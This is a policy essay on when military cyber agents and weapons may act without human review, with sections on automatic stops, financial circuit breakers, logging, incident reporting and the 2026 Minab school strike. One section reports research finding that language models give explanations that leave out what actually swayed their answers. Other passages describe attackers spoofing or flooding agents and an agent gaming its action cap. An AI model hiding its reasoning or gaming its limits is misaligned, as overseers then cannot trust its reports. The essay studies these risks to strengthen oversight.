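The strongest argument for letting cyber defences act without human review is that attackers no longer leave time for it. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, which measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. This time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028. A few years ago, an agency that took a day to approve a patch would have been in time to prevent most attacks on new flaws, but it would now be too late for many of them.

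The clock measures the first attack anywhere, so a given agency will often have more time. The figure for 2028 is also an extrapolation. But attackers have a lasting advantage. A criminal whose software breaks the wrong computer loses almost nothing, so he can ignore H and automate everything, which makes him faster at every step than a defender who reviews each one.

Review may also achieve little because the reviewers approve whatever they see. In that case q equals p, the left side of the rule is zero, and any delay makes review not worthwhile. *The Cipher Brief*'s article calls this the worst of both options. Its example is a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems and "digital escorts" in the United States entered the changes for them. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were approving.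 The article accepts that an agency can make review genuine by slowing the system or narrowing its scope. For the foreign server, where review could prevent a lot of harm, that is clearly better than abandoning review.

In missile defence, pausing for a review can lose far more lives than the review saves. Suppose ten seconds of hesitation adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing a ship with 300 people aboard, so that D, the expected loss from delay, is 30 lives. In the 2003 Iraq war, two of 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft, which gives a p, the chance that a launch is wrong, of 18 per cent. If each wrong launch kills a crew of two, even a perfect review would save only 0.36 lives per launch, far fewer than the 30 lost to delay, so the captain should let the system fire.

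If the aircraft nearby are airliners carrying 290 people, like the Iranian one that USS *Vincennes* shot down, a perfect review would save 52 lives per launch, more than the 30 lost by reviewing. But nobody can do a perfect review in ten seconds, and one that caught a third of the errors would save only 17, so the rule would still favour firing at once. The expected loss would then be 52 lives per launch, which no navy should accept. Comparing only these two ways of firing leaves out a better choice, which is to lower p before the ship enters such waters, for example by checking its identification equipment, obtaining flight schedules or keeping farther from civilian air routes.

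### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows p, q, H and D in advance, and p is especially easy to underestimate. It is the share of alarms that are false, but test reports usually give the error rate per computer examined. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of infected computers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy ones. On a network of 10,000 computers with ten infected, it will flag about 100 healthy computers and ten infected ones, so p is about 91 per cent.

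This nearly overturns the clearest result in the table. Only 9 per cent of the alarms are real, so waiting rarely lets an intruder spread, and D falls from 10 to about 0.95. If review cuts the error rate from 91 to 20 per cent, it prevents 0.71 units of harm per alarm. That is less than D, so acting at once on a single office computer is still slightly better.

An average value of H can also hide a small chance of disaster. Disrupting a foreign server might usually only inconvenience its owner but occasionally shut down a power grid. The people who would suffer have no say in the estimate, while the agency that sets the numbers bears the consequences of delay. It would help if officials outside the cyber unit estimated H and recorded it in the authorisation, so that investigators could later compare it with what happened. If plausible values lead to different answers, the agency should require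 review or reduce the agent's powers. The rule applies only to lawful actions, since a favourable calculation can't legalise an attack that the law of war forbids.

Many small reversible actions can produce an irreversible result. Suppose a hospital has 400 computers. Isolating one does one unit of harm, which the rule easily allows. Isolating all 400 has the same effect as cutting off the hospital's network, which does 10,000 units of harm, 25 times the 400 units counted separately. An agent that judges each computer separately could therefore isolate all of them without referring the decision to a person, even though it would have had to do so if it had treated them as a single action.

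The remedy is to apply the rule to the worst combination of actions that the authorisation allows, much as the ICRC wants commanders to consider every possible strike. Even isolating ten computers an hour could take the whole hospital offline after 40 hours. The authorisation also needs a limit on how many computers may be isolated at once in each building, and a lower limit for the ones doctors use.

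An adversary can deliberately cause the system's mistakes, so p depends partly on the enemy's choices. An attacker who learns which signs make the agent isolate a computer can plant them on healthy computers and get the agent to shut down the network it protects. Another could route an attack through a hospital in a neutral country and wait for the agent to strike back at the hospital. An earlier edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war.

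The enemy can also attack the review by generating so many alarms that the reviewers stop reading them. Blycha and colleagues propose that a flood of approval requests should automatically narrow the system's powers or bring in a second approver. Narrowing the system's powers limits the damage the enemy can provoke but may also disable the defence, which could be what the enemy wanted. A cap on the number of actions is still useful because it holds even when the enemy controls p. Evidence the enemy can't easily fake, such as a report from the person using the computer, helps keep p low.

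### Who approves US military cyber operations

US military doctrine already sorts cyber actions in roughly this way. It separates internal defensive measures, which defenders take inside the networks they protect, from response actions, which affect systems outside those networks without the owner's permission. Defenders can generally isolate an office computer under standing orders. Cutting off a military hospital is also an internal measure, so the commanders responsible for the network and the hospital can decide it together. Response actions and offensive operations both require a specific, coordinated military order, so disrupting a foreign server needs approval from much higher up.

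That approval starts with the president. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which President Trump signed in 2018, lets the president delegate defined authority to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. It replaced an Obama-era process in which significant operations needed a longer review by several departments and the president's approval. The memorandum is classified, so outsiders know it mainly from officials' descriptions. The Biden administration reportedly revised it in 2022 but kept much of the delegation.

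Congress supported this approach in the fiscal 2019 defence act. The act affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct military cyber operations, including clandestine ones, when properly authorised. It also allowed the president and the secretary to direct Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, against active campaigns of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The secretary must notify the defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation, but this notice is not a request for approval. Covert action by an intelligence agency instead requires a written finding by the president.

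These approvals cover whole operations rather than individual keystrokes, so they could apply to an AI agent with little change. No public rule specifies how much freedom software may have to choose targets within an approved operation. Since Directive 3000.09 and the HALO Act both exclude cyber capabilities, the order for the operation is the natural place to set that limit. An order could let an agent disrupt 12 named servers for 48 hours and require a person's approval before it acts on any other server.

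## Stopping a system automatically

An order that lets a cyber agent disrupt 12 servers is of little use unless something stops the agent before the thirteenth. Most people imagine an operator with a stop button. The harm a faulty system does before it stops is roughly

harm = a × h × t

where a is the number of actions per minute, h is the average harm per action, and t is the number of minutes people need to notice the fault, decide what to do and halt the system. ARI also treats the time between failure and human correction as the critical variable.

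Suppose an agent starts isolating healthy computers at 50 a minute. If its operators take six minutes to notice, three to decide and one to shut it down, it will isolate 500. A faster way to shut it down would save at most one of those ten minutes. To limit the number to 40, the operators would have to notice, decide and shut it down within 48 seconds.

A rule that halts the agent after 40 unreviewed actions has the same result even if nobody has noticed a problem. It would still stop a later version of the agent that works ten times faster after 40 actions, whereas a human who took ten minutes to respond would let that version isolate 5,000.

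The agent can continue while people review what it has done. If they confirm five actions a minute, it could take up to 90 actions in ten minutes, with never more than 40 unreviewed. Over a long period, the cap therefore limits the agent to the speed of its reviewers, which is a drawback when a real attack is spreading through hundreds of computers.

A stop does not reverse earlier actions, so a cap on a weapon has to count launches rather than hits.

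### Designs for an automatic stop

Engineers can build such a stop in several ways, and can combine them.

| Design | How it would work on the cyber agent | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Halts the agent at 40 unreviewed isolations | A counter the agent can't reset, and people to do the reviews |
| Anomaly threshold | Halts it when its behaviour is far from normal | A record of normal behaviour, and a measure that separates faults from real attacks |
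| Independent monitor | Separate software watches the agent and can cut off its access | Its own data, and a way to disconnect the agent without the agent's cooperation |
| Staged slowdown | Slows the agent first and halts it later | Early warning, and staff ready to use the extra time |
| Safe state on lost contact | Keeps existing blocks but adds no new ones if headquarters stops sending a regular signal | A state that really is safe |

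Raising the anomaly threshold reduces false stops but delays the stop when the agent is faulty. If the agent normally isolates two computers an hour, in unrelated incidents, a threshold of six in an hour would halt it needlessly about once every two and a half days. A threshold of ten would do so only about once every two and a half years, but a faulty agent would isolate four more computers before it was stopped.

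Real intrusions come in bursts, however, so the count will be highest when the agent is most needed. Comparing the agent's actions with the evidence for them would be better. Thirty isolations after 30 alarms from other sensors may be a proper response to an attack, but 30 isolations after three alarms probably means something has gone wrong.

Slowing the agent in stages gives operators more time without raising the cap. If the agent drops to five actions a minute after its first 20, it reaches 40 in nearly four and a half minutes instead of 48 seconds. That may be enough time for an operator to look at a few cases and decide whether to halt the agent early or let it run.

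The safe state is the hardest part of a weapon's automatic stop to design. A surveillance drone can often fly home when it loses contact, but a ship's missile defence can't safely be switched off while missiles are approaching. If an attack drone disarms when it loses contact, an enemy could disable it by jamming its communications, which is also a drawback of the HALO Act's rule.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

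Militaries publish little about automatic stops. Stock markets have used them since the late 1980s, and regulators have published second-by-second accounts of what went wrong.

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it would sell faster whenever other traders became more active, even if they were only selling to one another. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent, and outstanding offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

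An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes, according to *The Flash Crash* (2010) by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. The selling program that set off the fall kept running until 2:51, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery began before anyone had switched the program off.

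The pause did not cover individual shares, many of which kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. In a later version of the paper, they found that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. A monitor that checked one such firm for unusual behaviour might have found nothing wrong. The rule that worked monitored the market where all the programs traded, and the military equivalent would be monitoring the whole network as well as each agent.

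In 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on 1 August a signal intended for the new software switched it on. The function should have stopped sending orders once it had filled a customer's request. It kept sending them because Knight had moved the code that counted filled orders in 2005 and never retested the function.

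*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the result. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. The loss of more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, nearly bankrupted the firm.

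Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Its systems sent them 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw positions accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. At the day's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

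The staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. In the formula, t was already 45 minutes, and their attempt to shorten it increased a.

### The rules regulators introduced

After the flash crash, the SEC required or approved safeguards at three levels. The single-stock thresholds below are the original ones, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012).

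| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks by brokers | An order looks wrong or duplicated, or would take the firm past a preset financial limit | The broker's system blocks the order |
| Single-stock limits | The price tries to move more than 5 per cent from a recent reference price, or 10 per cent for less-traded shares | Trades outside the band are impossible; after 15 seconds at the limit, trading pauses for five minutes |
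| Market-wide halts | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third |

The pre-trade rule was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC found that Knight had broken it and fined the firm $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). One control Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders leaving its router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault quickly.

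Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply. A defence ministry would learn more by planting a fault in a system on a test range and seeing whether the stop works than by collecting the same sort of paperwork from its suppliers.

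The market-wide thresholds changed because the flash crash had not triggered the old ones. The lowest was 10 per cent and the market fell 9 per cent, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Earlier thresholds had become too low as share prices rose. A 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index was a 12 per cent drop in 1988 but only 4.5 per cent by 1996. A cap of 40 isolations could become too low in the same way if the network doubled in size.

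### What studies of the halts found

The evidence is most favourable for the single-stock limits. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) cites an analysis by SEC economists, who found, with some methods, that the limits reduced extreme temporary price swings compared with the simpler rule they replaced. Exchanges also had to cancel fewer trades.

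Getting the trigger right took several attempts. A single mistaken trade could set off the earlier rule, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. The new limits also caused needless pauses at first, because some reference prices were inaccurate. Pauses fell significantly once the exchanges corrected those prices.

Restarting proved as hard as stopping. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the limits caused 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015, and 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Those products averaged more than three halts each. Many of the shares the funds held had not started trading, so traders had little basis for pricing the funds when they reopened. The exchanges later agreed that trading in a stock could not resume anywhere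 until its main exchange had held an auction to find a sensible price. The second Patriot shootdown in 2003 was also a failed restart, because the launchers fired when the crew brought them back from standby.

The market-wide halts have had one big test, in March 2020, when they stopped trading four times as the pandemic spread. The exchanges set up a working group with industry advisers, and its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and done no apparent harm, but called the evidence that they had calmed the market inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and prices usually swing less as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. On all four days, the index also fell further after trading resumed.

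Even these well-rehearsed halts did not stop all trading, and exchanges had to nullify about 5,000 options trades made after the halts began. The MWCB Working Group recommended two measures that would also suit a military stop: a yearly test that includes important trading firms, and a separate organisation that also calculates the index, so that a failure at one company could not disable the trigger.

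More worryingly, a halt may make the event it is meant to prevent more likely. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may rush to sell before it, which pushes prices towards the threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of this "magnet effect" and compared it with E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold, trading volume rose and price swings grew at an increasing rate.

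In January 2016 China introduced a tight threshold for halting stock trading, a 5 per cent fall in the market. The rule stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts had increased volatility and delayed the market in finding a price.

By contrast, WFE, the stock exchanges' international federation, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. WFE's members run the halts, so they have an interest in the result, but the finding comes from detailed trading data. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that price swings increased immediately after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the worst-hit shares. The disagreement may last, because there are only four halts to study, all within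 ten days of the same crisis.

The researchers who found a magnet effect mostly want better triggers rather than an end to halts. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, since a large fall may be a reasonable response to bad news. The same reasoning supports halting a cyber agent when its actions don't match the alarms, not simply when it is busy.

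The magnet effect could also occur in military systems. A targeting team that knows its software will halt after ten more nominations may rush through the most doubtful ones, and an agent trained to block as many intruders as possible might learn to use up its allowance early. These are guesses, but testers could check for both by comparing behaviour near the cap with behaviour far below it.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

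Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash, but a military can't undo a missile strike, so it has to stop its systems earlier and accept more false alarms. It also has no equivalent of a share price, a single public number that shows within seconds how badly things are going.

A US market-wide halt also binds every trader in the country at once, so nobody can gain by trading while others are stopped. There was no such halt in the flash crash. The New York Stock Exchange's own rules slowed its trading while other exchanges continued, and Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected this mismatch made the crash worse. In war, no authority can halt both sides, so a system that stops automatically always leaves the enemy free to continue. Missiles would keep arriving during a 15-minute pause, and an intruder can do a great deal in a network whose defences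 have stopped.

An attacker may therefore try to cause the stop. If the cap is 40, the attacker could trigger 40 false alarms on unimportant computers and begin the real attack once the agent had halted. RAND's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Intelligence Agencies* (2016) describes a similar trick in trading, in which a program places hundreds of orders that its owner intends to cancel. Rival programs raise their prices in response, and the first program sells to them at a profit. The trick works because the owner knows how the rival programs will react.

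Keeping the exact threshold secret, or varying it at random within a range, would make this harder. Giving each part of the network its own cap would also help, because 40 false alarms in the canteen would then not stop the agent from protecting the command centre. The caps would have to add up to a total the agency could accept, since a real fault might reach all of them.

It is probably most useful for an automatic stop to switch to a simpler system rather than shut everything down. A cyber agent could fall back to a fixed list of firewall rules that people approved beforehand. A missile defence system could switch from its machine-learning classifier to older, rule-based software, whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify completely.

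The value of a fallback is easiest to see when nobody knows why the stop has triggered. Let f be the probability that the system is faulty rather than under attack, F the harm a faulty system would do if it continued, and A the harm an attack would do if nothing opposed it. Assume that a working system would defeat the attack. Halting is then better than continuing when

f × F > (1 − f) × A

With invented values of 20 per cent for f, 100 for F and 50 for A, the left side is 20 and the right side is 40, so the agency should let the system run despite the warning. But if a fallback can block 70 per cent of the attack, the right side falls to 12, and switching to the fallback is clearly better. The agency can then use a more sensitive trigger, because a false alarm does much less harm.

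A simple system can still be wrong, as the Patriot's rule-based software was when it classified a British jet as a missile. The fallback also has to work when the main system fails. During a crisis, Knight's staff went back to their earlier software, which contained the fault. An agency that relies on a fallback should therefore run it regularly with the operators who would use it, and retest it whenever engineers change the systems around it.

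## Records, incident reports and investigations

An automatic stop limits the damage a fault can do, but people still have to find the fault before they can safely switch the system back on. To do that, they need records of what the system did and time to study them. This work can also make up for some of the review that the system's speed prevents, because a reviewer can spend hours the next day on a decision the system made in milliseconds.

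Later review is also cheaper, because the agency can check a sample. If it reviews a share s of all actions, the staffing formula becomes

N = s × λ × t

If there are 1,000 targets a day and each takes two hours to review, reviewing a 5 per cent sample requires five people on duty at all times, while reviewing every target requires 84.

Later review prevents more harm when the system would have repeated the mistake many times. If a cyber agent wrongly blocks 20 addresses a day and reviewers find and fix the cause after three days, it makes 60 wrong blocks instead of 7,300 in a year. Reviewing a strike on the wrong building can't help the people who were inside, though it may protect people in other buildings that the same database lists incorrectly. An agency can therefore replace prior review with later review for frequent, reversible actions, but it needs both for lethal strikes.

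### What to record

To reconstruct a decision, investigators need at least the following.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the date of each image and database entry | Whether the evidence was old, missing or false |
| Model version | Whether the fault arrived with an update |
| Settings, including operating limits | Whether someone had loosened a limit |
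| Output, with its confidence score | What the system recommended |
| What the operator saw | Whether a warning was on the screen or three menus away |
| Time taken | Whether the operator could have checked anything |
| Action and result | Who approved, changed or refused the output, and what happened next |

Records can easily omit what the operator saw. An investigator who finds a warning in the database may then blame an operator whose screen never displayed it.

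Engineers can rerun a decision if they know the inputs, model version and settings. A language model's output is partly random, so they may need many runs. They also need access to the old version, so an agency that rents a model should require the supplier to keep every version used in operations.

Storage space rarely limits record-keeping. An agent that takes 100 actions a second makes 8.6 million log entries a day, which take up about 86 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes each. Keeping records is harder for weapons, because a missile destroys its own records and a drone keeping radio silence can't transmit its log. The launching unit therefore has to save the inputs and settings before launch.

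Agencies also lose records. Dutch aircraft bombed a weapons workshop in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. In March 2025, weeks after an official commission had reported on the strike, the Dutch defence ministry said it had found footage it had believed lost. Logs should be kept for a fixed period on a separate system that neither the software nor its operators can edit.

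The Pentagon's ethical principles call for AI to be "traceable", with auditable methods and data sources, but they don't list what to log. Senator Kelly's bill, S. 4682, goes further by requiring autonomous weapons and other military AI to keep records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, to the extent practicable. It doesn't mention the model version, the operator's screen or the time taken. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, but its logging rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, is a useful model. The rule covers the time of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

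### A model's account of its own reasons

"Decision logic" is the hardest of these records to supply. A language model can generate a fluent explanation for any recommendation, but it does so the same way it generates other text, and the explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the recommendation.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't tell from an explanation alone whether it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

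An experiment is better evidence than the model's own explanation. If a targeting tool nominates a building and its explanation cites a radar signal, engineers can delete the signal from the recorded inputs and run the model again. If the model still nominates the building, the nomination didn't depend on the signal. The explanation is still useful as a lead, but it needs checking, as an operator's memory does and as the reports from the crew of USS *Vincennes* did.

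### Choosing which cases to review

Suppose a system takes 7,000 actions a week, and the agency is willing to accept errors in 1 per cent of them. Auditors check 100 actions at random each week, and the agency suspends the system if they find too many errors. The table gives the chance of suspension for several thresholds.

| Errors that trigger suspension | Chance of suspending a system with 1% errors | Chance of suspending a system with 5% errors |
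|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 56% |

A threshold of four would cause a needless suspension about once a year and detect the worse system within two weeks 93 per cent of the time. But the worse system would take about 700 wrong actions in those two weeks, so the agency needs limits and automatic stops as well.

The sample would also have only a one in 70 chance of including any particular strike, so auditors should review every case of the most serious kinds, such as a report of dead civilians, an effect on someone else's network, a breach of an operating limit or an automatic stop. One such case may justify suspending the part of the system involved until somebody knows the cause. If a wrong strike relied on a five-year-old image, the commander could pause strikes on every target that relies on images that old, provided the log records their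 dates.

Auditors, like operators, need independent evidence, such as a later satellite picture. They should also sample cases in which the system did nothing, because if a cyber agent ignores an intrusion, there is no action to review.

### The incident repository in S. 4682

Operators notice many faults that an audit would miss. S. 4682 would have the Pentagon collect their reports in a central repository, which would cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons and so would include Maven. The reportable events are:

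- malfunctions that affect the use of force
- unintended or anomalous behaviour by a weapon system
- a system selecting or engaging a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fires
- failures between people and machines that affect control
- other safety events that the secretary of defense adds

The third item makes many near misses reportable. These are events that could have caused harm but did not. If software nominates a school as a target and a reviewer rejects it, the engineers may never hear of it unless someone has to report it. Near misses also supply more data than disasters do. If reviewers catch nine errors in ten, for example, there are nine near misses to study for every wrong strike.

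The bill doesn't define a near miss or set a deadline for reports. The events it lists mostly concern force and weapons, so the reporting duty may not cover cyber agents. The certification rule probably doesn't cover them either. An incident in which an agent cut off a hospital by mistake might be reportable only if the secretary added such cases to the list. The Pentagon would have to analyse the reports, share the lessons across the department and brief the defence committees twice a year.

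A separate part of the bill, on training and supervision, lets operators raise concerns about a system's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". This helps a sergeant who thinks the software is bad more than one who nearly approved a strike on a school because he was rushing, since the bill promises neither confidentiality nor immunity to someone who reports himself. The protection also doesn't mention intelligence analysts or engineers. Otherwise, the bill directs the Pentagon to model its reporting practices on aviation's, as far as practicable.

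### How aviation safety reporting works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 but soon realised that pilots would not readily admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports, and NASA's analysts may call them for details. The analysts remove names and other identifying facts before adding each report to a public database. They also alert the FAA and others to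 urgent hazards.

The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has no other recent violations. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

The system has received more than two million reports. Nobody knows how many lives it has saved, because airlines improved their training, aircraft and warning equipment over the same decades. No US passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and most people in the industry give reporting some of the credit.

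An Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that aeroplanes and helicopters had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times near that airport in just over three years. The data showed the danger, but nobody with authority had changed the helicopter route. A Pentagon repository could fail in the same way unless a named official has to respond to each serious pattern by making a change or explaining in writing why not.

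Secrecy makes aviation's incident reporting hard to copy. Aviation learns quickly because any airline can read reports of another's near misses, but a public list of the images that fool a targeting system would help an enemy. Removing names also does little to protect the people who report when only one unit uses the system. On a cyber team of 40 people, everyone will know who was on shift. Officers also have a reason not to report, because their next promotion depends on the superior whose unit the report embarrasses. A low number of reports can therefore mean either that the system is safe or that the crew is afraid to report, so it would be a mistake to judge commanders by it.

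Armed forces have partly solved these problems for aircraft. British military crews file near misses as Defence Air Safety Occurrence Reports. After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually runs a safety investigation, which can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate accident investigation, whose findings it can publish. The Pentagon could extend both arrangements to AI and have a security-cleared body outside the operational chain receive the reports. The protection should cover honest mistakes and near misses, but not deliberate violations. When civilians have died, a confidential safety inquiry can't be the only one.

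### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the school was in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had been part of the base until it was fenced off and converted into a school more than a decade ago. Staff rang parents to fetch their children after hearing that Tehran was being bombed, and some pupils were still waiting when the missiles struck. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the full toll at up to 168.

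The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that US military investigators had preliminarily blamed a US Tomahawk aimed at the base, and that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told several other news organisations much the same, so both US responsibility and the use of outdated data are well supported. The Pentagon has formally confirmed neither, and President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible.

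A government analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the systems involved didn't share data, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

The claim that officers ignored warnings rests on three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises their account, in which the targeting platform gave repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence and officials passed over them for "expediency". This is compatible with the lost note, because the targeters may have known that the file was old without knowing that the site was now a school.

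AI's role is the least certain. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the unpublished investigation lists overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Overreliance could mean that software picked the building, or that people skipped a check because they trusted the software or were keeping up with it. No public evidence supports the first reading. The second fits the reported alerts, but nobody outside the government can test it.

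Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Both companies have an interest in the answer, but Amodei's uncertainty is plausible because the government holds the operational records.

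People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA got the location of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong and target databases did not show that the embassy had moved. An intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand. At Minab, investigators could use the logs to check whether AI made any difference. They would need to know when the imagery was taken, how the software ranked the building, what alerts appeared on the operator's screen and how much time passed before approval.

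The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported. Central Command appointed an investigating officer from outside its own chain of command, according to a letter from House members released by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026). But in April the findings went back for review to Central Command, which had drawn up the coordinates. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed more examination. In May the head of the command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. By October, Hegseth's advisers were telling colleagues that the report would stay private until after the November elections, according to the Bloomberg account.

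Tracing a complicated failure takes time, but the Pentagon could have accepted responsibility and released an interim account in the meantime. It did both within a month of the August 2021 US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. The delay also slows fixes. In October, the House members asked Hegseth what had changed in targeting since Minab, after a March letter got no substantive answer.

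Congress has heard more about the general danger than about the Minab strike. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for its hearing on 16 September, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. They gave the warning about human approval that Oliverio reported. None represented the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic, so the hearing was unlikely to establish what happened at Minab.

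### The offices that investigate civilian harm

The Pentagon had been building a system for this work. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm set out 133 steps, including opening a research and training centre, placing staff in each regional command and building a common database of incidents. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives. Slow hiring and weak direction from the steering committee had already caused delays. Then senior officials proposed major changes. Although no decision had been announced, the department's components stopped funding the database about seven months before its planned first use, and staff left or moved to other work. By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully met any of the objectives.

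The inspector general concluded that the department may not comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying.

The civilian-protection programme's staff fell from nearly 200 to about two dozen before the Iran war, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command kept one of its 16 posts but later refilled a handful. The Army's leadership had called the programme redundant, and Hegseth regarded it as a distraction from lethality. Yet when he polled the top commanders, none chose to abolish the programme. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

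Nobody can show that a full staff would have saved the school. Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped its work on updating the Pentagon's no-strike lists, which name protected sites and were known to be out of date. That work might have caught the error, but officers could have ignored an updated list too.

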